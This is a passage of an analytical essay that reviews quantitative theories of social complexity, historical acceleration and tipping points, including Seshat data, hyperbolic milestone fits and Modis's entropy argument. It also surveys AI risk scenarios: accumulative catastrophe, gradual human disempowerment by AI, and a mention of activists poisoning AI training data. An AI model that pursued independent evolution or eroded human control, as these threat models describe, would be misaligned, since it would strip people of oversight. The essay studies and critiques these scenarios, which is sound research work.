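They call the boundary at −2.5 the Scale Threshold and the one at −0.5 the Information Threshold. In their interpretation, a society grows until it is too large to run without better records and means of exchange, and further growth then depends on writing, money and similar tools. One of their examples is the Kansai region of Japan, which scored −0.57 in AD 400, 0.20 in AD 500 and 1.64 in AD 600, by which time it had a national treasury and a script modelled on the Chinese one.

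Anthropologists have found a similar effect on a much smaller scale. *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression* uses data on the Hutterites, a religious group whose farming communities divide when they grow too large. The chance that a community reaches critical stress, and so has to split or change how it makes decisions, is 50 percent at 127 people and 99 percent at 158. This threshold is a range a few dozen people wide, and Shin and colleagues likewise describe their threshold as "elastic and porous".

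Most American societies in the sample do not fit the pattern. Cahokia, near present-day St. Louis, came close to the Scale Threshold in AD 1200 with a score of −2.57. Of the six American regions, only Cuzco, under the Inca, passed the Information Threshold. Shin and colleagues suggest that a lack of animals able to carry people or heavy loads kept most American societies too small to need writing. The Inca had llamas, which carried goods, and kept records on knotted cords. But in AD 1500 they had an overall score of 0.02 and a very low balance score of −2.26. An empire could evidently reach that size with little of the information processing that Seshat measures, so the Information Threshold is not a strict requirement. The sample leaves out the Maya, Teotihuacan and the Aztecs, who would be the obvious cases to check.

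The method has other limits. The main results come from inspecting graphs, some bands in the middle of the range contain only about 20 data points, and successive centuries in one region are not independent cases. Shin and colleagues think that one striking pattern in the data, the division of societies into two clusters, is largely an artefact of when each region's records begin. *The two types of society* (2020), which also used Seshat data, largely replicated earlier findings of two such clusters and treated them as real forms of social organisation.

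The order of events does not establish their cause. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022) tested 17 possible causes and more than 100,000 combinations of them on Seshat data. In the best-supported model, social complexity grew because of more productive farming and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. Food and war may therefore have made states grow, and the growing states may have needed writing. The two accounts are compatible, since a society may need both pressure to expand and the means to govern what it gains.

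The idea that change comes in bursts has better support. Turchin and Gavrilets (2021), in *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution*, reviewed the Seshat studies and found periods of apparent standstill broken by rapid change, which they attribute mainly to competition, war and imitation between societies. Kohler, Bird and Wolpert, in *Social Scale and Collective Computation*, have since developed the two thresholds into a general "Thresholds Model", in which passing the Information Threshold allows more or less unlimited growth. They regard the model as tentative and exploratory, according to *Development of writing may have uncorked bottleneck in 'collective computation'* (2022).

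This evidence is incomplete by the three-part test of a tipping point. Feedback between size and record-keeping is plausible, and the averages bend where one would expect. But Shin and colleagues did not test whether societies that passed a threshold stayed beyond it, and they suggest that some societies may have collapsed because their information processing failed to keep up with their size.

### Harms that accumulate

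The Seshat records end before industrialisation, so they contain no evidence about what happens when machines handle the information. Researchers rely on scenarios to study that question, and two influential ones describe a slow process with an outcome that cannot be reversed.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which a single superintelligent system causes abruptly, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from ordinary AI systems weaken society over the years, until it collapses after an event it could once have survived.

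In her example, set in 2040, fabricated media have made it hard to agree on facts, and household devices have become entry points for hackers. Surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these harms would have threatened humanity on its own. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can no longer cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

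While the loop gain g is below 1, a shock of size 1 has a total effect of 1/(1 − g), which is 5 when g is 0.8, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If accumulating harms push g towards 1, the same cyberattack does far more damage, so an observer who looked only at the size of each incident would miss the danger.

Kasirzadeh does not estimate where the threshold lies and leaves that to later work. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of disruption in the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is evidence that a shock can reach every country, but not that the damage would be irreversible, since economies and supply chains recovered. An irreversible collapse would also require damage to the means of recovery, which she assumes but does not demonstrate.

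### Gradual disempowerment

The other scenario does not require a breakdown. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the US, pay for labour equals about 60 percent of output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even harmful ideologies need living followers, which limits how destructive they can become.

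If AI systems become better and cheaper at most of these roles, that dependence weakens. Companies that keep people in charge lose to those that don't, and states face the same pressure from their rivals. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some oil states that rely on oil revenue instead of taxing the public. People could still vote and spend money, but their choices would have less and less effect. In the milder version they remain comfortable while losing influence, and in the extreme version they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

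Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the usual remedies might fail. Taxing AI profits to pay every citizen an income would solve the economic problem but make citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying for further automation. Losing influence in one area therefore makes it harder for people to keep it in others.

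This process requires neither a sudden leap in capability nor an AI system that seeks power. It would work even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Society could become richer and more complex while people lost control of it, although theories of growing complexity often treat complexity and human control together.

Kulveit and colleagues specify the mechanism well, but they list its tipping points, the thresholds beyond which people could not regain influence, as a question for research. Their argument also depends on AI replacing people in nearly all important roles, because people who kept an advantage in some essential roles would keep some bargaining power.

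### Resistance and the social singularity

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the public are only onlookers in both scenarios. The scenarios include many feedback loops that make matters worse and almost none that hold the process back. Disruptive technology has provoked organised opposition before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička expects AI to create opposing blocs too, one of people whose livelihoods depend on it and one of people it has displaced. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths because their laws and institutions differ.

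The criticism is partly fair. Kasirzadeh's scenario does include protests and riots, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and revolution, but opposition does not change the outcome in either case. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early, and that strikes lose their force when machines can do the work. Jedlička's examples show that conflict is likely, but not that it would succeed, and he concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived.

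Jedlička's more original point is that expecting the technological singularity can cause a break in society before it arrives, or even if it never does. He calls this break a "social singularity". People act on what they expect, and their actions can make the expectation come true or prevent it from doing so. If enough depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Kulveit and colleagues describe one effect of this kind, in which people stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take and thereby make automation more necessary. Jedlička adds that expectation can also work against the technology. A social singularity requires a response strong enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed, so protest alone does not qualify.

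Such a break could come with little warning. Jedlička refers to threshold models of collective behaviour, which go back to the sociologist Mark Granovetter. In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people are deciding whether to join a riot. One will start it alone, one will join after seeing one other person riot, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who needed to see one rioter now needs to see two, the riot stops at a single person. The average attitude in the two crowds is almost identical, so an opinion poll would show little difference between them.

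This also makes the theory hard to test. Jedlička allows that society might follow the path of gradual disempowerment for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it, so a quiet decade would not count against him. His definition nevertheless implies some requirements that evidence could meet or fail:

- *Cause.* People act because of AI they expect. Anger over jobs already lost would be an ordinary reaction to harm.
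- *Effect.* Companies or governments change course in a way that they otherwise would not have.
- *Discontinuity.* The response spreads by its own momentum and lasts, unlike a gradual tightening of rules.

An event in 2026 shows how demanding these requirements are. Opponents of AI tried to poison training data by planting corrupted material where developers would collect it, which Jedlička cites as an early sign of resistance. Their stated aim was to halt the development of the most advanced systems, which meets the requirement for the cause but not for the effect, since Jedlička acknowledges that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

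The other is the warning about an intelligence explosion that Chan and colleagues issued on 28 September, after his paper appeared. It concerned a threshold that they believed AI had not yet reached. Its signatories included senior figures at leading AI companies, who are better placed than protesters to change the course of research. But the warning alone was only a request for action. It would be evidence for a social singularity if it helped set off a rapid series of lasting restrictions on automated AI research, and if records of those decisions showed that the expected explosion was the reason. If governments only added reporting rules over several years, ordinary policymaking would be enough to explain them.

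Jedlička's definition also covers people who speed up AI because they believe a threshold is near. He notes that the United States and China are already putting large resources into AI, partly for military purposes. If each government raced to reach superintelligence before its rival, the social singularity would bring the technological one closer.

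## Historical acceleration that reaches an inflection point

Bentley and O'Brien saw no way to forecast the next stage of culture from the archaeological record, but a group of Big Historians thinks the dates of past stages do allow a forecast. In their account, the major transitions in life and society have come at ever shorter intervals for four billion years, so regularly that a simple equation fits them. The equation goes to infinity at about the present, and most of the group take this as a sign that the acceleration is ending.

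In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, the psychologist Akop Nazaretyan (2017) credits three people with independently finding the pattern: the Australian economist Graeme Snooks, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov and Kurzweil. In 1909, the American historian Henry Adams had already calculated that history would reach a singular point in 1921 or, by a second method, in 2025.

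### From waiting times to rates

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil plotted each milestone by the number of years until the next one. Panov had already inverted this measure in 2003, dividing one by the years to the next milestone to get the macrodevelopment rate, in milestones per year. If the next milestone after the industrial revolution came 125 years later, the rate at the start of that interval was 1/125, or 0.008 a year. The inverted graph is a mirror image of Kurzweil's and adds no information, but it shows a quantity that grows, so it is easy to compare with standard growth equations.

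The comparison came from Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. He took 27 milestones that Modis had compiled and Kurzweil had reused, from the first stars of the Milky Way to the internet, and found that this curve fitted best:

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Here y is the macrodevelopment rate in year t. R-squared, the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, was 0.999. Korotayev had fitted the denominator's exponent by computer and got 1.003, which he dropped because it was so close to 1.

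With 2.054 rounded to 2, the equation gives the yearly rate of major shifts as 2 divided by the number of years left before the singular date. In 1829, 200 years before that date, the rate was 2/200, or one shift per century. In AD 29 it was 2/2,000, or one per millennium. Two million years ago it was about one per million years.

The table compares the intervals in Modis's list, counted back from 2000, with those the equation gives.

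| Milestone | Date | Years to the next milestone | Years according to the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 2 billion years ago | 1 billion | 974 million |
| First mammals | 210 million years ago | 71 million | 102 million |
| Farming | 11,000 years ago | 6,093 | 5,370 |
| Printing, Renaissance | 1461 | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial revolution | 1775 | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics, cars, aircraft | 1900 | 50 | 63 |
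| Structure of DNA, transistor | 1950 | 45 | 38 |

The equation overestimates the interval after the first mammals by 44 percent. An error this large barely lowers R-squared, because the rates in the list differ by a factor of more than 100 million.

### A second list

Korotayev admits that he had serious doubts about Modis's and Panov's work, including their choice of milestones and many of the dates. He began to take it seriously when he found that their two lists gave nearly the same curve.

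Panov's list has 20 transitions, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He compiled it in Moscow, mostly from Russian books and articles, without knowing of Modis's list, and the two lists share no sources. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, mostly with different dates. Yet the best-fitting curve for Panov's list is 1.886/(2027 − t), again with an R-squared of 0.999.

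The shared shape is more impressive than the shared date. Panov himself used another method and arrived at 2004. He assumed that each phase is shorter than the last by a constant factor α, so transition n falls T/αⁿ years before the singular date. T is the age of life, about four billion years, and he estimated α at 2.67. This puts the first two transitions after the origin of life at 1.5 billion and 560 million years ago, close to the dates in his list. But it puts the twelfth, the beginning of farming, at about 30,000 years ago, while his list dates it to 9,000 to 12,000 years ago. Sergey Grinchenko, using a different series and method, obtained a singular date of 1981.

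In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) later reported the reverse pattern in the early universe, with the rate of transitions falling in proportion to the time elapsed since the Big Bang. Korotayev concedes that this fit "seems too good", since it follows largely from how the rate is defined, and the same doubt applies to the lists for life and society.

### Hyperbolic or exponential

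Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential, but Korotayev objects that an exponentially growing rate would take the same time for every tenfold increase, and the fitted rate did not. It took 1.8 billion years to rise tenfold between two billion and 200 million years ago, but only 1,800 years to do so between AD 29 and 1829. A hyperbola follows this pattern because its value rises tenfold whenever the time left before the singular date shrinks to a tenth.

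The curve also follows the hyperbolic growth law y′ = y²/C, where C = 2.054. Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil overlooked this, since Kurzweil's book uses the function 1/x to illustrate a mathematical singularity only a few pages after its milestone chart.

Part of the dispute is over the word "exponential", because Kurzweil also says that the rate of exponential growth increases. But unlike an exponential, Korotayev's hyperbola cannot continue past 2029. The last milestone on Modis's list dates from 1995, and by Korotayev's equation the next ones would fall in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, with infinitely many more before 2029. If Korotayev's curve is right for the past, the pattern has to break by then.

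### The population equation

One hyperbola of this kind has already broken: the one that von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted to world population in 1960. Their equation for the years AD 1 to 1958 was a constant divided by the time left before 13 November 2026, raised to the power 0.99. Korotayev uses a rounded version, with population N in millions:

N = 215,000/(2027 − t)

It fits estimates for the years 1000 to 1970 with an R-squared of 0.996. The table sets it beside rounded United Nations estimates.

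| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Annual growth the equation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.3% |
| 1970 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2010 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 43.0 | 8.0 | 20% |

Actual population growth peaked at about 2.2 percent a year in the 1960s, as LePoire notes in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*. That was faster than the equation required at the time, so population briefly caught up with the curve. But by about 1982, the equation required growth faster than that peak.

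According to Korotayev, the hyperbolic curve of von Foerster and his colleagues really implied that a centuries-old pattern of population growth was about to end. They did not expect an infinite number of people. The pattern ended within about a decade, more than 50 years before the curve's singular date. A hyperbola's singular date is therefore a poor guide to when growth will change course, because it sets only the latest possible time.

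### More people, more inventors

The usual explanation for why population followed a hyperbola is a feedback loop between people and technology, which the economist Michael Kremer set out in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). A larger population has more potential inventors. It also benefits more from each invention, because an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. Better technology then supports more people, some of whom become inventors.

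Two assumptions turn this into an equation. The first is that technology improves each year by a percentage proportional to the number of people. The second is that population grows in step with technology, because technology determines how many people the land can feed. The percentage growth of population is then proportional to population itself:

N′/N = N/C, or N′ = N²/C

With C at 215 billion, a population of one billion grows by 0.47 percent a year and a population of three billion by 1.4 percent.

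The first assumption is crude. Vidiella and colleagues' model of copying, for example, implies that new ideas can spread less easily in a larger population. But the loop explains why growth sped up for so long, which constant birth and death rates cannot do.

Alexey Fomin connected this loop to the milestones. He calculated that in the human part of Panov's list, population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 from one transition to the next, while the intervals between transitions shrank by about the same factor. Suppose that each transition multiplies population by α. The number of transitions n is then the number of times population has multiplied by α since some starting value k:

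n = ln(N/k)/ln α

If N follows von Foerster's hyperbola, n increases each year by

1/(ln α × (2027 − t))

This has the same form as the equation for population. Korotayev concludes that population growth and the acceleration of macrodevelopment were two aspects of a single process, at least until the early 1970s. With α at 2.67, the constant is 1.02, about half the 1.886 he had fitted. Part of the gap arises because Korotayev assigns each rate to the start of its interval. Fomin found that assigning it to the middle brings the fitted constant closer to 1 than to 2.

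The derivation covers only the last part of the curve, because there were no inventors for most of the four billion years. For the earlier period, Korotayev appeals to a more general feedback, in which a more complex system needs less time to reach the next level of complexity. He doesn't explain why biological evolution and human invention should produce the same constant.

### From a singular date to an inflection point

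The loop broke because technology kept improving but no longer brought a proportional increase in population. As countries grew richer, people had fewer children, a change demographers call the demographic transition.

Korotayev sees no reason to expect technological change to become many times faster around 2029. He interprets the singularity date as a sign of an inflection point, after which the pace of development slows for the long term. He thinks this slowdown began decades before that date. He places the turn in 1973, when world output also began to leave its earlier accelerating path, and cites studies of weaker economic and scientific growth. Modis also expects deceleration.

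Korotayev's case against a literal singularity is strong, since anything finite that follows a hyperbola must eventually leave it. His inference that leaving the hyperbola means slowing down is much weaker. Population has more than doubled since 1970. If the rate of transitions were still proportional to population, it would now be more than twice the 1970 rate and would peak only when population does. LePoire cites a projection of about 11 billion people around 2100. Korotayev can reply that the proportionality held only until the early 1970s, but in that case later population figures are not evidence about the pace of transitions.

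The argument also rests on the assumption that inventors are people. In the models of automated AI research, better software directly increases the number of researchers, which would restore the broken link between technology and the number of inventors without additional births.

Korotayev later worked with Leonid and Anton Grinin to fit another hyperbola to technological transitions over the past 40,000 years. The fit was again close (R-squared of 0.99), but the singular date moved to the early twenty-second century. According to *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, by Panov, LePoire and colleagues, Korotayev and the Grinins expect a powerful new acceleration after the 2030s, followed by a slowdown late in this century and early in the next. An ageing population would first help to drive the acceleration and later hold it back.

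This is compatible with a slowdown since the 1970s only if the slowdown is a pause between two bursts. It also makes the theory harder to test, because neither slow progress before the 2030s nor rapid progress during them would count against it.

### LePoire's nested curves

An ordinary logistic curve, with its falling percentage growth rate, is a poor description of this history, because the growth rate of population rose for thousands of years. LePoire therefore combined hyperbolic and logistic growth. In *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, LePoire proposes

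y′ = k[y(1 − y)]²

where y is the share of the eventual total that a system has reached. While y is small, this is almost the same as y′ = ky², the hyperbolic case. As y approaches 1, the factor (1 − y)² brings growth to a halt. The percentage growth rate is highest at y = 1/3, and the yearly increase is highest at y = 1/2, the inflection point.

LePoire meant the equation for complexity, but it can be checked quickly against population. Population growth peaked in percentage terms in the 1960s, when there were about 3.3 billion people. If that was a third of the eventual total, the ceiling is about 10 billion and the inflection point was at 5 billion, which the world reached in 1987. Both figures are reasonable. Complexity can't be checked this way because nobody knows its eventual total or what share the world has reached.

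In the "nested" part of the model, a large S-curve consists of smaller ones. LePoire divides the history of life on Earth into three phases according to where information is stored, an idea he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Each phase is about a thousand times shorter than the one before. Six steps that each shorten by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, give this reduction.

| Phase | Main store of information | Start of each step (years ago) |
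|---|---|---|
| Life | DNA | 5 billion, 1.5 billion, 500 million, 150 million, 50 million, 15 million |
| Humans | Brains | 5 million, 1.5 million, 500,000, 150,000, 50,000, 15,000 |
| Civilisation | Writing | 5,000, 1,500, 500, 150, 50 |

The last four steps are a commercial revolution, the age of science and exploration, industry, and information technology. LePoire rounds every date to a number starting with 5 or 15, so some of the regularity comes from his rounding. For example, he dates the start of farming to 15,000 years ago, while Modis dates it to 11,000 years ago.

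LePoire bases the nested pattern on physics, where he found that discoveries in each subfield followed an S-curve and that the subfields together formed a larger one. The first step in a new field has to be large enough to define the subject but small enough for people to complete. A first step that covers 16 percent of the large curve ends one standard deviation before its midpoint, and about six steps of that size complete the curve. LePoire acknowledges that he doesn't know why there should be six or seven steps.

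He suggests that change after the inflection point may mirror change before it. If the midpoint was the year 2000, the twenty-first century would see change at roughly the pace of the twentieth, and later centuries would see less. A strict mirror image of the table would put the next transitions in about 2050, 2150 and 2500. He presents this as one possible pattern. It assumes that the curve is symmetrical, and a half-complete curve cannot provide evidence of that.

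### After the turn

In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire names four ways the trend might continue: utopia, chaos, a slower pace or collapse. The title refers to an experiment in which physicists brought two pieces of plutonium as close together as they dared. When a tool slipped, the radiation was lethal. LePoire thinks society may run a similar risk by getting too close to the singular date.

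He imagines two alternative histories to find out what sets the limit. In a world without coal and oil, early steam engines could still have burned wood, and scientists would still have discovered electricity. But wood would have run short, research would have had less energy, and acceleration would probably have stopped before technology reached its present level. In a world that adopted cheap, safe nuclear power after 1945, acceleration might have lasted longer, but if institutions could not absorb new technology quickly enough, the extra energy would only have brought society closer to chaos.

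LePoire says that these thought experiments can offer insight but no proof. They do separate two explanations, a shortage of energy and a shortage of social capacity, that a fitted curve cannot tell apart. He prefers the slower pace because people would lose less to obsolete skills and equipment and would have more time to test new technology and deal with its side effects. Complexity could still increase, as it has in software, where standard tools now hide many of the details from programmers. However, slowing down is not automatic. *Insights from General Complexity Evolution for Our Current Situation* (LePoire, 2023) argues that natural ecosystems have feedback that restrains growth, whereas the economy has largely escaped such restraints.

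Nazaretyan attaches more importance to the date. He places it around the middle of this century and expects a turning point comparable to the origin of life, with three possible outcomes:

- *Collapse.* Civilisation breaks down, and eventually the living world does too.
- *Temporary stability.* Complexity stays near its peak for a time but cannot remain there indefinitely.
- *Breakthrough.* Civilisation reaches a higher level of complexity and begins to influence the cosmos beyond Earth.

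Which of these happens depends on what Nazaretyan calls the techno-humanitarian balance. A society's internal stability rises with the quality of its cultural restraints, R, and falls as its technology, T, becomes more powerful. If stability were simply R/T, doubling technological power while improving restraint by only 50 percent would reduce stability by a quarter. More powerful technology protects a society against droughts, invaders and other outside shocks, but leaves it more exposed to its own leaders and to violent individuals.

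Nazaretyan's main evidence is that killing has become rarer as weapons have become deadlier. From 2000 to 2010 about 500,000 people a year died by violence in a world of nearly seven billion, or about 7 in every 100,000, which he considers a record low. Restraint must have improved, he argues, or better weapons would have produced more deaths. But he has no separate measure of restraint. Whether a society had enough can be judged only by whether it survived, so the theory can accommodate either result. By 2017 he thought the astronomer Martin Rees had been too optimistic in giving civilisation even odds of surviving the century.

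Korotayev rejects the mid-century date, pointing out that Snooks never calculated a singularity date, that Kurzweil did not extrapolate a hyperbola, and that Panov's result was 2004. The danger remains even without a deadline, since weapons could advance faster than restraint in any decade.

The forecast of slowing is less secure because AI might come to surpass people in every respect. Panov and colleagues describe a slowing "arm" of evolution after the Big Bang and an accelerating one that began with life, and they ask whether a third is about to start. At most earlier transitions, the new level contained the old one, as many-celled animals contain cells. If AI cannot develop without people, or chooses to stay with them, the two could form a joint system in the same way. If it can improve itself unaided, it could begin a separate line of evolution without people. Panov and colleagues leave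 open whether the third arm would speed up or slow down, so the end of the old acceleration would not rule out an intelligence explosion.

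## Complexity that peaks and then declines

Modis expects complexity to fall, whereas Korotayev and LePoire expect it to keep growing even as history stops accelerating. In Modis's account, complexity is peaking now, with AI, and milestones of similar importance will arrive further and further apart. He developed this view first by counting milestones and later by borrowing an idea from the physics of entropy.

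### Complexity from the spacing of milestones

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, began with 302 dated events from 13 lists. The sources included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a list that the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer drew up for him. He treated each cluster of dates as one milestone, which left 28, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome in 1995. Korotayev later fitted his hyperbola to the same list.

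To estimate how much complexity each milestone added, he started from a definition. A milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the number of years until the next milestone. The idea is that an event matters more if it changes more, and also if the new state of affairs lasts longer. He then assumed that all the milestones on the list are about equally important. If I is their common importance and ΔT the number of years until the next one, the complexity a milestone adds is

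ΔC = I/ΔT

The units are arbitrary, so I can be 1, which makes this exactly Panov's macrodevelopment rate under another name.

Under this rule, a milestone's score depends only on how soon the next one arrives, which has odd consequences. In Modis's latest list, 400,000 years pass between the domestication of fire and the next milestone, but only 28 between the Internet and AI, so fire adds about 1/14,000 as much complexity as the Internet. An invention never followed by another of equal importance would add none. If the list is sound, the rule reasonably measures the pace of change. Equating that pace with complexity needs further justification, since a society could stay very complex for centuries without a new milestone.

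### The forecast of 2002

Modis plotted the complexity each milestone added against the milestone's number in the sequence, because the recent milestones are too close together to show on a calendar scale. He then compared an exponential curve, where each milestone adds 2.13 times as much complexity as the one before, with a logistic curve. On the logistic curve, total complexity follows an S-shape, so the additions rise to a peak and then shrink.

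The logistic curve fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 percent against 30 percent for the exponential. Each figure is the chance that random errors would produce a misfit at least as large if the curve were right, not the chance that the curve is right. Because 30 percent is far too high to reject the exponential, Modis also appealed to common sense. On the exponential curve, the next gaps would be 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and all future milestones would arrive within 26 years.

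The curve he rejected is exponential in milestone number, which makes it hyperbolic in calendar time. It is therefore much like Korotayev's curve, and it reaches a singularity in about 2021. Such a pattern had to break, but the gaps between milestones could stop shrinking without starting to widen.

On the logistic curve, growth was fastest around 1990, and the next three gaps between milestones were 38, 45 and 69 years. Modis first counted these from 2000, which gave 2038, 2083 and 2152. He later counted from the 1995 milestone, which moved the first two dates to 2033 and 2078.

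Other results in the 2002 paper make the peak less certain. Only Modis's own list covered the twentieth century adequately, so it supplied most of the evidence for the part of the curve where the peak lies. He also tried the method on Richard Coren's list of 13 transitions and found a midpoint of about 1860. He considered this good agreement, which it is on the scale of cosmic history, but an error of 130 years is very large for a forecast of the coming decades.

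The paper also divides history into seven phases, from the formation of the galaxy to a scientific phase that began with the Renaissance. In each phase the rate of change climbed steeply and then levelled off, and the twentieth century was one of the level stretches. The previous six level stretches had each ended with another step up. Modis expected this one to end with a step down because the large curve had passed its midpoint, but he had drawn the seven smaller curves by eye rather than fitting them.

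### From slower growth to decline

In 2002, Modis used "complexity" for the accumulated total, so a falling rate of growth meant that complexity would still rise towards a ceiling, but more slowly. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024; first published in 2022), he kept the same data and curve but identified the accumulated total with entropy and used "complexity" for what each milestone adds. Under this definition, a falling rate meant that complexity itself was falling.

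The justification comes from physics. Entropy measures a system's disorder, meaning how many ways its parts could be arranged without changing its overall appearance. In a closed system it does not decrease. Complexity, as Modis uses the word, is how hard the system is to describe. As cream mixes into coffee, entropy keeps rising, while complexity rises and then falls. At first the cream sits on top, entropy is low, and the description is short. Partway through, the cup is full of swirls that take a long time to describe. When the two have mixed completely, entropy is at its maximum, but the description is short again.

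Modis (2024), in *The relationship between entropy and complexity quantitatively*, worked out a simpler case, a die that wears down as it is thrown. As its corners become rounded, it can also come to rest on a corner, which makes the result harder to predict. Eventually the die is a sphere and every throw gives the same result. If all outcomes are equally likely, one throw carries 2.58 bits of information with six possible outcomes, 2.81 with seven and zero with only one.

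In these examples he has entropy following an S-curve and complexity peaking about where entropy grows fastest. He therefore wrote

C = dS/dt

where C is complexity, S is entropy and dS/dt is how fast entropy is growing. The slope of an S-curve is always bell-shaped, so complexity must decline once entropy has passed its inflection point.

### How far the physics carries over

Modis proposed the equation as a new definition of complexity, so it can't serve as evidence that complexity will fall. The claim that the entropy of human society follows an S-curve and has reached its midpoint needs evidence, but nobody has measured this. Modis concedes that the equation does not hold in general, since it would give any system in equilibrium zero complexity. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) calls the argument a thermodynamic analogy.

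He also acknowledges that sequences with the same entropy can have many different levels of complexity, as the physicist Wentian Li showed in *On the Relationship between Complexity and Entropy for Markov Chains*. A system's entropy is therefore not enough to tell how complex it is.

The coffee example has a more specific problem. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette simulated the cup as a grid of cells in which neighbouring bits of coffee and cream swapped places at random. They blurred the picture, compressed it and used the file size as a measure of complexity. The file size rose and then fell, and Modis (2022) cites this as a quantitative demonstration that complexity declines symmetrically.

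But days after the simulation appeared online, the mathematician Brent Werness found a serious error. Aaronson explained in a blog post, also titled *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, that complexity never becomes large in this model. The bump in the results probably came from rounding at the border between coffee and cream. He and his co-authors still think that complexity commonly rises and falls in closed systems, but demonstrating this requires a model with more structure than random swapping. Modis's papers of 2025 and 2026 describe the study as unpublished and do not mention the error.

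In a comment under the same post, Aaronson gave what amounts to a counterexample to C = dS/dt. In a version of the model where the particles do not interact, the use of free energy (energy available to do work) should rise, peak and fall, and so would entropy production, but no interesting structure ever forms.

Modis quotes the physicist Sean Carroll, who wrote in a 2016 book that complexity "is about to begin declining". On his podcast Mindscape, however, Carroll describes the rise and fall as natural but not inevitable, and thinks that neither the universe nor life on Earth is anywhere near saturation. The universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old and will reach maximum entropy in roughly 10¹⁰⁰ years. Earth is also not a closed system. For every photon it receives from the sun, it sends about 20 weaker ones back into space, and this export of entropy lets living things build and maintain order.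 Modis accepts that the human world is an open system, but replies that the rate of entropy change governs what happens in such systems. Even if it does, that rate is not necessarily a measure of complexity.

The physics therefore makes a peak in complexity conceivable but gives no reason to expect one in the twenty-first century, so that date depends entirely on the milestones.

### Fourteen milestones from fire to AI

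*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) dropped the milestones that predate humans, which had almost no effect on the fit, and added AI. Modis started from 128 events. Most came from Sagan, Boyer, a list he had compiled with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 suggestions from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, two of whom contributed. He fitted one curve to all the events and another to the 56 that appeared at least twice, with similar results.

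The second version has these 14 milestones. Each date marks when the milestone began to affect society, so AI is dated to 2023. The last column shows the gaps that the fitted curve implies.

| No. | Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Years according to the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Domestication of fire | 700,000 years ago | 400,000 | 202,000 |
| 2 | *Homo sapiens*, speech | 300,000 years ago | 200,000 | 90,000 |
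| 3 | Burial of the dead | 100,000 years ago | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | Rock art | 40,000 years ago | 30,000 | 18,000 |
| 5 | Farming, first cities | 8070 BC | 4,620 | 7,860 |
| 6 | Wheel, writing | 3450 BC | 2,914 | 3,500 |
| 7 | Buddha, Greek democracy | 536 BC | 1,121 | 1,560 |
| 8 | Zero and decimals | AD 585 | 928 | 700 |
| 9 | Printing, scientific method | 1513 | 287 | 318 |
| 10 | Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 | 149 |
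| 11 | Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1903 | 46 | 74 |
| 12 | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 | 42 |
| 13 | Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 29 |
| 14 | AI, big data, social media | 2023 | Not yet known | 27 |

The curve is the slope of a logistic function:

ΔC = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(n − n₀))) × (1 + e^(α(n − n₀)))]

Here n is the milestone number, n₀ = 13.71 is the centre of the curve, α = 0.8119 is its steepness, and M = 0.1849 is the total that the additions approach. The fit has an R-squared of 0.980.

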